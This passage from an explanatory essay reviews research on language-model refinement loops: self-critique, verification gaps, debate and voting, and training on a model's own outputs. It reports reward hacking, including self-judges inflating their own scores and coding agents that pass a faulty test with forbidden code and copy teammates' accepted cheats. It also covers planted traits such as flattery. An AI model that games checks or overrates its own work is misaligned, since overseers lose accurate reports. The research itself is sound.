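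Each chain would run for five rounds, even if the model marked an earlier draft as final. Every prompt would include the question and the latest draft. Twenty chains per puzzle would give 2,000 for each version. Some chains would start from the model's own answer and others from a planted right or wrong answer, to distinguish a pull toward the prior from a tendency to keep whatever draft is in the prompt.

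For comparison, the model would also answer from scratch the same number of times. Majority voting over those answers would work poorly here. If a model gets an altered yes-or-no puzzle right 40% of the time, a vote over nine independent answers is right only 27% of the time, because the familiar, wrong answer usually gets more votes.

The main results would be accuracy after each round and the share of errors that match the familiar answer. If accuracy fell on the altered puzzles but rose on the originals, that would be strong evidence of a pull toward the prior. If accuracy fell just as much on the reworded puzzles, resemblance to the famous version would probably not be the cause. The researchers could also borrow a measure from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which uses another model to check whether an answer or its reasoning mentions a conflict between a supplied text and stored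 knowledge. Here it would separate chains that never mention the altered condition from those that mention it but don't apply it.

Another set of chains would get outside feedback on whether each answer was right. These chains need questions with many possible answers, because telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right one. Tao and colleagues tried one round of such feedback on questions with four options. Guessing at random among the other three would have fixed 33% of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41%, but Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large fixed only 17%, so telling a model that its answer is wrong does not guarantee a better one.

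Some of the feedback should be false. In *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025), three models corrected their mistakes on brainteasers more than 80% of the time after seeing the right solution. But models also very often accepted a flawed solution presented as the correction to a sound one. False feedback would show whether a model that abandons the familiar answer has checked the altered condition or only accepted the feedback.

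## Whether the critic can recognise a better answer

The fourth premise of the argument against refinement loops is that nothing in the loop selects for truth. In most loops, only the critic could do so, and it runs on the same weights as the writer. The critic has no information that the writer lacked, so it may seem unable to judge an answer any better than the writer could produce one.

### Checking an answer and producing one

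A model that usually fills in a small Sudoku wrongly may still be able to tell a right grid from a wrong one. In a Sudoku with four rows, four columns and four two-by-two blocks, each row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Filling in the grid can take trial and error, because a wrong number may not cause a conflict until several moves later. Checking a finished grid takes only twelve short checks and requires no knowledge beyond the rules.

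Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the **generation-verification gap**. They define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that writes the answers, g is the critic that filters them, and J is average accuracy. When one model does both jobs, a positive gap means that it can pick out its better answers. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had the same model judge each answer once.

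The gap was large for Sudoku. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the grids, and filtering raised this by 17 percentage points. The same model answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

A short formula shows what the filter has to do. If a share p of the answers is right, and the critic accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then the share of right answers among those it accepts is

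p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Only the ratio of a to b matters. If all the puzzles were equally hard, the Sudoku result would correspond to a critic that accepts correct grids 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. For trivia, the ratio would be about 1.01.

Checking an answer can be simple in principle but too hard for a particular model. Qwen2 7B, for example, gained nothing from checking its own Sudokus. A positive gap can also arise without critique. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats majority voting as a kind of verifier and finds a positive gap on three sets of questions.

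Later work qualifies the trivia result. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time when somebody proposed it and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If its own wrong guesses were as easy to reject as the altered scores, 87% of the guesses it accepted would be right. They are probably harder to reject, since they were plausible enough for the model to generate.

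Davidson and colleagues attribute the gap to how often a fact appears in training. They trained eight small models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough exposure. After further training on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well as the new one, so a critic like this would not object to an outdated draft.

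### Scores that rise while quality does not

Many refinement loops work on prose or translations, which have no simple test of correctness. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work on such tasks. Their measure of self-bias is the average difference between the model's score and the true score:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (model's score for output i − true score for output i)

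In the translation task, the models translated from Yoruba into English and revised their work for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. A human rater scored 50 translations from the start and 50 from the end for each of three models.

| Model | Self-bias before revision | Self-bias after ten rounds |
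|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations, even though the models' scores for them had risen. One sentence described mice that had once been diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently", but left the error in place. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

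Part of this growth would occur with any imperfect critic. The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score went up. When scores contain random errors, this rule favours versions the critic overrates, and every round offers another chance to find one. Xu and colleagues saw the same effect without any revision. When Llama 2 7B picked the best of several translations by its own scores, its self-bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

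Another of their tests is better evidence that models favour their own style. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase translations from a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations. Self-bias then rose for all three models, mainly because paraphrasing made the translations worse but the models judged them to be better.

The revised translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. The loop therefore selected for something other than accuracy.

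Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found a similar split with essays. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge, revising 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge and human readers with a humanities background scored the essays from 1 to 10 on the same rubric. Their scores began close together, but the judge's then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the last round. "Reward hacking" means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure.

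The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was also statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of history, even if one of them saw more than in the conditions that produced inflation. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared context leads both to misread the rubric in the same way.

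GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but the human scores for its later drafts went up. Even with GPT-3.5, humans and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. They disagreed about depth, detail and style, where a reader's judgement matters more.

Comparisons between judges give more mixed evidence of self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found it in every model tested that handles both images and text, though it was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and weak in GPT-4o. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma and a Llama judge favoured their own model families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges, while a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8. Such comparisons would miss a bias that all the judges share.

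### Errors that a model misses in its own text

A critic can also overlook an error that it is able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained it, for instance by giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. In the other, the error stood in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. Tsui defines the **self-correction blind spot** as

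1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its correction rate when errors are in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's text but 21% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed to correct the errors.

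The figure is much lower for errors that models make themselves. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model may miss the rest because it lacks the necessary knowledge or repeats the same faulty reasoning, and attributing the text to a user fixes neither problem.

Tsui also did not ask the models to look for errors, as a refinement loop would. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told the model to check its work. In some versions, they also repeated the result in the prompt, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a tool or an entry in the model's memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the model openly rejected the result 23 to 93 percentage points more often with the most effective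 label.

The final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right result silently and ignored the wrong one. Some of the increase in open rejections came from repeating the claim and marking it off from the surrounding text, which made it easier for the model to find. The study had only 30 problems per combination, but it suggests that a request to check can prevent much of the damage Tsui measured. It also suggests that a written critique can leave out an error that the revision then avoids.

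*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested separately whether models can detect, locate and correct their errors, using mathematics problems that each model had got wrong.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

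Claude corrected almost three times as many answers as it recognised as wrong, so many of its corrections must have come from solving the problem again without first recognising the error. GPT-3.5's high detection rate is hard to interpret, because a critic that rejects everything would score 100% on a test containing only wrong answers.

The hints in the last column gave the model's own judgement of which step was wrong. GPT-3.5 and Claude did worse with them. DeepSeek corrected eight of its 30 errors with hints and five without, although the study concludes that hints hurt every model. Accurate hints may work better. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues, which found that models can repair an error when given its location but have trouble finding it.

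A convincing critique is also poor evidence that a model judges well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could recognise a teenager's writing, then had them explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, with 68 of 114 using words such as "stereotype". But when it judged the texts without knowing their source, it was the least accurate of the six models and the most confident.

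### Training models to correct themselves

Developers can train a model in new habits of criticism, whereas prompts can only draw on the habits it already has. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, a method that trains a model over two attempts at a problem and rewards it for correct answers. On competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first.

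SCoRe training raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%, and changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The critique score (CS) therefore rose a little, but most of the benefit came from a higher confidence level (CL), because the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone.

SCoRe's reward depends on known answers, so training puts outside information into the weights before the loop runs. Such a loop can meet the third premise, that no information about the truth enters after the start, and still violate the fourth.

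Tsui also traces the blind spot to training. Ordinary training examples contain polished answers and almost never a mistake followed by a correction, whereas the examples used to train reasoning models contain many such corrections. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of the second kind, its blind spot shrank by 76%. It shrank on mathematics problems too, although over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of rechecking. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one. A negative blind spot means that a model recovers better from errors in its own text than from errors in text written by others.

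The accuracy figures in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* support the same conclusion. After the researchers planted an error early in each solution, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 still solved 89% of the GSM8K problems, down from 96%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% to 43%, and the two smallest models fell from 88% to about 10%.

QwQ 32B, another reasoning model, solved 66% of problems when the planted error was in an opening it had written itself, but only 24% when another model had written the opening. Its error checking seems to depend on a familiar style. Such a model could lose some of the benefit of its training in a loop that gives it a draft it didn't write.

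### Critics for mathematical proofs

Some of the best evidence for model critics comes from mathematics, where systems now commonly write a proof, criticise it and revise it in a loop. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes two early successes. One loop used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, far more than the same models solved without the loop. Another system, Aletheia, which has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, solved six of ten research problems whose solutions were not yet public.

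A loop that only returned a model to its first-pass distribution could not have produced the Olympiad result. The loop used much more computation than a single attempt, and many fresh attempts might also have included a correct proof, but someone would then have had to identify it. Majority voting works for numerical answers but is little use for proofs, because two proofs can differ in every line and still both be right or both be wrong.

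How strict such a critic is depends heavily on its prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge of proofs under many prompts. With one prompt, 33% of the model's positive verdicts were right, and it identified 87% of the actual positives. With another, those figures were 76% and 56%.

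The critic's strictness matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 100 attempts, and the critic accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, only about half of the proofs it accepts are correct. Running the loop for longer makes the critic more likely to accept a proof, but doesn't make the accepted proof more likely to be correct.

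Long projects add another risk because later steps build on earlier ones. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Danus and Ansatz, that store intermediate results for reuse once a language model has reviewed them. If the reviewer accepts a false result, other agents may rely on it. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that systems working in ordinary language are prone to subtle gaps in logic, particularly when they judge their own long proofs. Some developers have responded by dividing the reviewer's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one agent flags possible errors and another decides whether they are real.

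### Feedback from outside the model

Chen and colleagues observe that when models do correct themselves, the signal typically comes from outside the model, such as from a tool or from running the code. Ren and colleagues also found that an external checker helped more than the model's own critique in their rule-finding puzzle.

Running code helps because the result does not depend on the model's assessment of the program. If a program that should add the numbers from 1 to N returns 10 for N = 3, it is clearly wrong, because the answer should be 6. But a test covers only the inputs somebody chose, so a program that always returns 6 would pass this one.

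Feedback can help a great deal without containing the answer. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini the location, type and severity of each translation error, but left the corrections to the models. All three improved over five rounds. The human score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and to −1 after two. However, the program that found the errors had access to a correct translation. The result shows that these models could repair errors once something reliable had pointed them out.

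Retrieval, which adds documents found by a search to the prompt, can supply facts that the model never learned. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they point out that the model still has to judge which documents to believe, and that language models write a growing share of them.

Human labels are expensive, but a small set can improve a model's grading. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) used about 1,000 expert labels to correct how GPT-5-mini grades individual steps of mathematical solutions. The model was too strict, approving 7.8 percentage points fewer steps than the experts. The researchers told it this in plain language, including which kinds of step it underrated, and had it grade new steps. After one round, the difference was 0.9 points and accuracy had risen from 79.0% to 85.7%. A second round added little.

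The labels made the grader approve more steps but did little to help it tell good steps from bad ones. The experts had approved 91.6% of the steps, so a grader that approved everything would have been more accurate than GPT-5-mini even after the correction. On a sample with equal numbers of good and bad steps, its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The method also copies any consistent bias in the experts' labels, and nothing in the procedure would reveal it.

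### Proofs that a program checks

Proof checkers give much stricter feedback. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes using Lean to check a result about equations for a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Gemini DeepThink wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and Claude Code, a programming agent, turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. When Lean rejects a step, it reports where the problem is, so an agent can revise that part. The models' priors could affect how they approached the proof and how long they took, but could not make Lean accept a step that did not follow.

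If each round were a fresh attempt and the loop stopped at the first one that passed, the chance of ending with a particular draft y would be

P(y | accepted) ∝ P(y) × A(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and A(y) is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. A model with a strong preference for a wrong proof would take longer to finish, but a sound checker would never let it finish with that proof. The model's prior still decides which of the acceptable proofs comes out. And if the model never writes an acceptable proof, the loop runs until somebody stops it.

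The same formula shows the method's limit, because the loop finds whatever the checker accepts. A faulty checker could accept a false theorem. Lean also accepts any axiom a user declares, so an agent could assume the result it was supposed to prove. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, for instance by requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3, every conclusion follows from them, and Lean will rightly accept the proof.

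A model's prior can also re-enter when the model formalises the problem. Suppose a model translating the altered chameleon puzzle into Lean writes 13 purple chameleons, as in the famous version, instead of 15. It could then produce a valid proof that the chameleons can never all match, which is the wrong answer to the altered puzzle. Lean has no access to the original question, so it cannot detect the substitution. Somebody has to compare the formal statement with the question and check the axioms, though the statement and axioms are usually much shorter than the proof.

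## Loops that involve other models or retrained ones

The theorem about Bayesian learners assumes that every learner has the same prior and learns from a single predecessor. Many working systems break one or both assumptions. For example, one company's model may revise another's draft, several agents may read each other's answers before revising their own, or a developer may train a new model on text written by the previous one.

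### Chains of learners with different priors

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) simulated chains of learners who disagree about a grammatical rule. Each learner sees ten sentences, estimates how often the rule applies and writes ten sentences for the next learner. One type of learner expects the rule to apply in 67% of sentences but holds this view weakly, as if it rested on three earlier sentences. The other type expects 9% and holds this view more strongly, as if it rested on eleven earlier sentences.

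A chain with only one type settles at that type's expectation, as the theorem predicts. In a chain drawn half from each type, the average expectation is 38%, but the chain settles at 27%. The weakly committed learners mostly follow the sentences they receive, while the strongly committed ones keep pulling the chain back. The long-run average can be worked out from the model:

limit = Σ pᵢ wᵢ μᵢ / Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = sᵢ / (sᵢ + n)

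Here pᵢ is the share of learners of type i, μᵢ is the rate they expect, sᵢ is the number of sentences their prior counts as, and n is the number of sentences each learner receives. The weak type has a weight of 3/13, and the strong type has a weight of 11/21, more than twice as much.

If both types held their views equally strongly, the weights would cancel and the chain would settle at the plain average, so disagreement alone does not distort the result. In a broader set of simulations, Navarro and colleagues found that the average belief shifted substantially only when the most extreme learners were also the most confident and no equally confident learners held opposing views.

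When those conditions hold, a small minority can pull the chain toward its preference. In another simulation, 95% of learners had no preference and 5% strongly favoured the rule, and the chain came to follow the rule almost 80% of the time. When learners always picked the most probable hypothesis, nearly all of them adopted the rule. The formula also shows that the minority has more influence when learners pass on more data. The chain follows the rule 61% of the time with ten sentences per learner and 78% with a hundred, because the undecided learners follow the data more closely while the committed ones still give it limited weight.

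The stubborn learners may also be better informed. Navarro and colleagues asked 320 people in the United States and Australia who would win the 2016 Australian election, after a tipsy friend suggested one of four names. Most of the Americans took the friend's suggestion, while the Australians tended to name Malcolm Turnbull whatever the friend said. The researchers then used these answers to simulate chains of people. Chains made up only of Americans most often named Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, but Turnbull became the most common answer once 10 to 20% of the people in a chain were Australian.

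If two language models take turns revising a text, then according to the theory, the text will end up closer to the preferences of the model whose revisions depend less on the input. That model may have more knowledge of the subject, or just stronger default tendencies.

### Learning from several predecessors at once

The population's final distribution of hypotheses can also differ from the prior when all the learners share the same prior. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, compared large populations in which each learner receives all its data from one member of the previous generation with populations in which each datum may come from a different member. The two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each datum is 95% reliable. When learners receive three data from one teacher, 60% of the population ends up with the favoured hypothesis.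 When the data come from several teachers, 98% does if both hypotheses start out equally common.

A learner who must choose one hypothesis favors the majority by more than its share of the data. Suppose two observations support one hypothesis and one supports the other. One observation from each side cancels out, leaving one that is 19 times as probable under the majority's hypothesis. Ignoring the prior, the learner picks that hypothesis 95% of the time, although only two-thirds of the data support it. The next generation's data are then even more one-sided.

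The starting point now permanently affects the outcome. If fewer than about 45% of the population start with the favoured hypothesis, the other one takes over, even though every learner considers it less probable in advance. More data also exaggerates the outcome, whereas with learners who maximise, less data does so.

In the earlier two-hypothesis example, the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2 and each data point is 90% reliable. When each learner receives three data points from one predecessor, the true hypothesis has a 20% share in the long run, but when the three come from different predecessors, its share falls to about 4%, even if every learner starts with the truth.

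Smith suggests that more sophisticated learners might restore the link to the prior if they recognised that their data could come from people with different hypotheses. The outcome of a refinement loop that shows a model several earlier answers therefore depends on how the model treats disagreement among them.

### Debate and voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. The final answer is usually the one with the most votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote.

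In their model, each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then reads the other agents' answers and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose an agent's urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, so the agent is right with probability 0.6. If it reads five answers from agents with identical urns, on average three of them are right and the urn ends up with six right balls out of ten, so the probability is still 0.6.

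In general, if p is the agent's probability of being right, s the number of balls in its urn and n the number of answers it reads, the expected probability after a round is

(s × p + n × q) / (s + n)

where q is the average probability of being right among the agents it reads. If q equals p, so does the result. The agent's accuracy is then a martingale, so it stays the same on average, although individual debates still go up or down. If all five answers happen to be wrong, the probability falls to 0.3, and if all five are right it rises to 0.8.

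These agents respond to a split in proportion to the votes, so their average stays the same, while Smith's learners favour the majority, so theirs moves. In both models the agents grow more alike, which makes voting less useful. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If a neutral debate first brings all five to the same answer, the group is right only 60% of the time.

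Choi and colleagues tested five agents on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. In the debates, every agent read all the other agents' responses.

| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

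Voting alone did best for both models, and more debate made the result worse. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the theory that debate is neutral can't easily explain the arithmetic results, where Qwen's five-round debates ended at 67%, compared with 81% for one agent and 99% for a vote. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, debate and voting were nearly equal on the two sets tested.

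The agents can also become overconfident. They all see the same question, so agreement among copies of one model adds little evidence, yet each answer is added to the urns as if it were a new observation. Navarro and colleagues give the example of jurors who have all heard the same trial and can see the previous juror's vote. Each juror alone would favour the plaintiff with probability 0.6, but treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. In the long run, 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. Choi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debates often converged on the majority's view even when it was a common misconception.

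*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the martingale result with a more favourable rival theory from Hu and colleagues (2025), in which debate can beat the majority vote if at least one answer strongly fits the correct concept. The two theories disagree over whether agents can tell that such an answer is better. In the urn model they cannot, because right and wrong answers each add one ball.

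Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the gain over voting into three parts:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but some agent is right, and R is the fraction of those that debate corrects. N is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is the fraction of those on which debate finds the answer. V is the share on which the vote is already right, and L is the fraction of those that debate makes wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 80% of questions, only a minority is right on 10%, and no agent is right on the remaining 10%. If debate corrects half of the second group and a tenth of the third, but makes a twentieth of the first wrong, accuracy rises by 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 percentage points.

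In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 3B showed no upward drift. The newer Qwen3 4B, however, averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 answers. Most of that gain came from a set of 60 questions on moral topics, where accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with the vote. Across the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points.

Variety among the agents makes it more likely that at least one starts with the right answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that, in the urn model, this improves the starting point, but later rounds still don't move the agents toward or away from the right answer on average. For debate to move them toward it, agents also have to give more weight to confident answers, and confidence has to correlate with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar result by training models so that their private critique of the debate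 favours the truth.

Most of the evidence on variety comes from versions of one model. Zhao and colleagues added small random changes to a model's weights and chose versions whose right answers complemented each other, which improved average accuracy. Choi and colleagues gave one model several personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist. Debate among the personas reached 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for a vote, but voting did much better on school mathematics. Models from different companies may differ more in their errors, which would help, but they may also differ more in how readily they give way, which would let one model dominate.

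### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also spread behaviour that they rarely show alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An agent could stay honest by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault.

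When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the team experiment, agents could open a file with each teammate's code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. All of these agents used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the first round, before there was any work to read, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, and without it only 4 of 68 team agents did. One line of the prompt can therefore greatly change an agent's starting tendency.

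The number of teammates in view probably explains much of what followed. If each agent had read the work of one random teammate, the rates above would have put cheating in the next round at 34%, almost the same as in the first:

0.33 × 0.94 + 0.67 × 0.04 = 0.34

But the teams had 4 or 16 members, and a single cheat in the file was usually enough. The same calculation gives 67% with three teammates in view and 94% with fifteen. These figures are rough, because cheating also rose with the number of cheats in view.

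Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission or because the cheat shows them a method that works. There is some evidence for permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the only change was a line in the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the method matters too, since many agents copied cheats that had no approval. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated.

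In both cases, the agents learned something new from their teammates. They behaved differently than they had alone because the file showed what the faulty test would accept. A refinement loop with a bad checker could go wrong in the same way, with each model learning from the last how to satisfy the checker.

The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 17% to 58% after one accepted cheat, and GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied more than GPT-5.5 did.

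Cheating also spread when no label marked it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the file had marked a cheat as accepted. In one comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after the warning, against 20% when the cheat had no label.

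Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. Most of this influence disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rate was 39%.

### Training on a model's own text

A retraining loop puts such influences into the weights. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Some of this loss comes from random sampling and would occur even without bias. If a phrase appears in one text in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand texts will miss it 37% of the time, and the next model will have no example to learn from.

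*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tests whether the losses also follow the patterns of iterated learning. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, which the researchers used to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

Rare forms disappeared first. With Llama, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as "It was John who left", disappeared earlier than plain statements. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. "Wrung" became "wringed" within three generations, while "went" mostly survived all ten.

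The study also measured structure, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. Higher scores indicate more structure, and human text scored 0.43.

| Starting text and selection | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Highly regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

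Without a filter, structure rose and then fell. Both kinds of starting text ended with almost the same level of structure. This is better evidence that they converge than the loss of rare forms, which random sampling alone could cause.

The quality filter kept the 70% of passages that did best on three tests: whether a reader could extract answers from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether their meaning survived a summary. Keeping a random 70% did not help, and structure ended at 0.33. This parallels the earlier experiments in which languages kept their structure only when the people using them had to communicate. However, the filter rewarded clear and coherent writing, so it could still keep false passages that were written that way.

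It is less certain that the outputs converged on the prior in the strict sense. The models wrote at temperature 0.8, and the software excluded the least likely tokens, so common forms appeared slightly more often in each generation than the model's own probabilities implied. Lower temperatures made the rise and fall happen sooner. A direct test would be to compare the tenth generation's text with what the original model writes before any fine-tuning.

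### Traits that researchers plant

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that training a model on its predecessor's outputs seldom amplifies the predecessor's traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) If such training always amplified traits, a slightly flattering model could have very flattering successors. The researchers trained models to show one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, mystical bliss and contempt for humanity. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the outputs, and repeated this for several cycles. GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

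The traits mostly faded or stayed level. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model. This happened in 12 of 270 runs that trained on free-form documents. Training on chat answers also produced a few cases, but they were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up with 24 starting examples but faded almost to zero with 26. Ten repeats of one such run, from the same first model but with different random choices, did not reproduce the growth.

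When a trait was amplified, the writing usually got worse. The most optimistic model, for example, produced little but lucky emojis. Each trait was tested with only 12 questions and scored by one automated judge, so small changes in the scores mean little, but this kind of measurement error could not hide a general tendency for traits to keep growing.

The results were different with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and each cycle continued from the latest weights. Optimism and bliss grew over the cycles in a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The writing often stayed coherent, although sentences became shorter. When the researchers started each cycle from the original weights instead, the growth mostly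 disappeared.

Ren and colleagues had earlier used repeated preference training on Llama 2 7B without planting a trait. In each round, the model wrote several answers, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and training favoured the best over the worst. The answers grew much longer over the rounds, and GPT-4 judged them more helpful. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but demanding brevity more strongly made the answers clearly less helpful.

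### Priors, weights and selection

One 2026 study found steady drift and the other found almost none, but much of this apparent conflict disappears once the prior is identified. In both studies, each generation started from the same original model, so the prior is that model's own tendencies, which include a planted trait only weakly or not at all. When superstitious optimism fades over several cycles, the chain may be returning to its prior, as it may be when irregular verbs give way to regular ones.

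The effect of data size also fits this reading. Chains of Bayesian learners approach the prior more slowly when each learner sees more data, and Roe and colleagues found that traits lasted best when each cycle used hundreds of examples or more. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted for 20 cycles, though it could still fade eventually. Guo, Wu and Yiu found that structure peaked earlier when they used a tenth of the passages.

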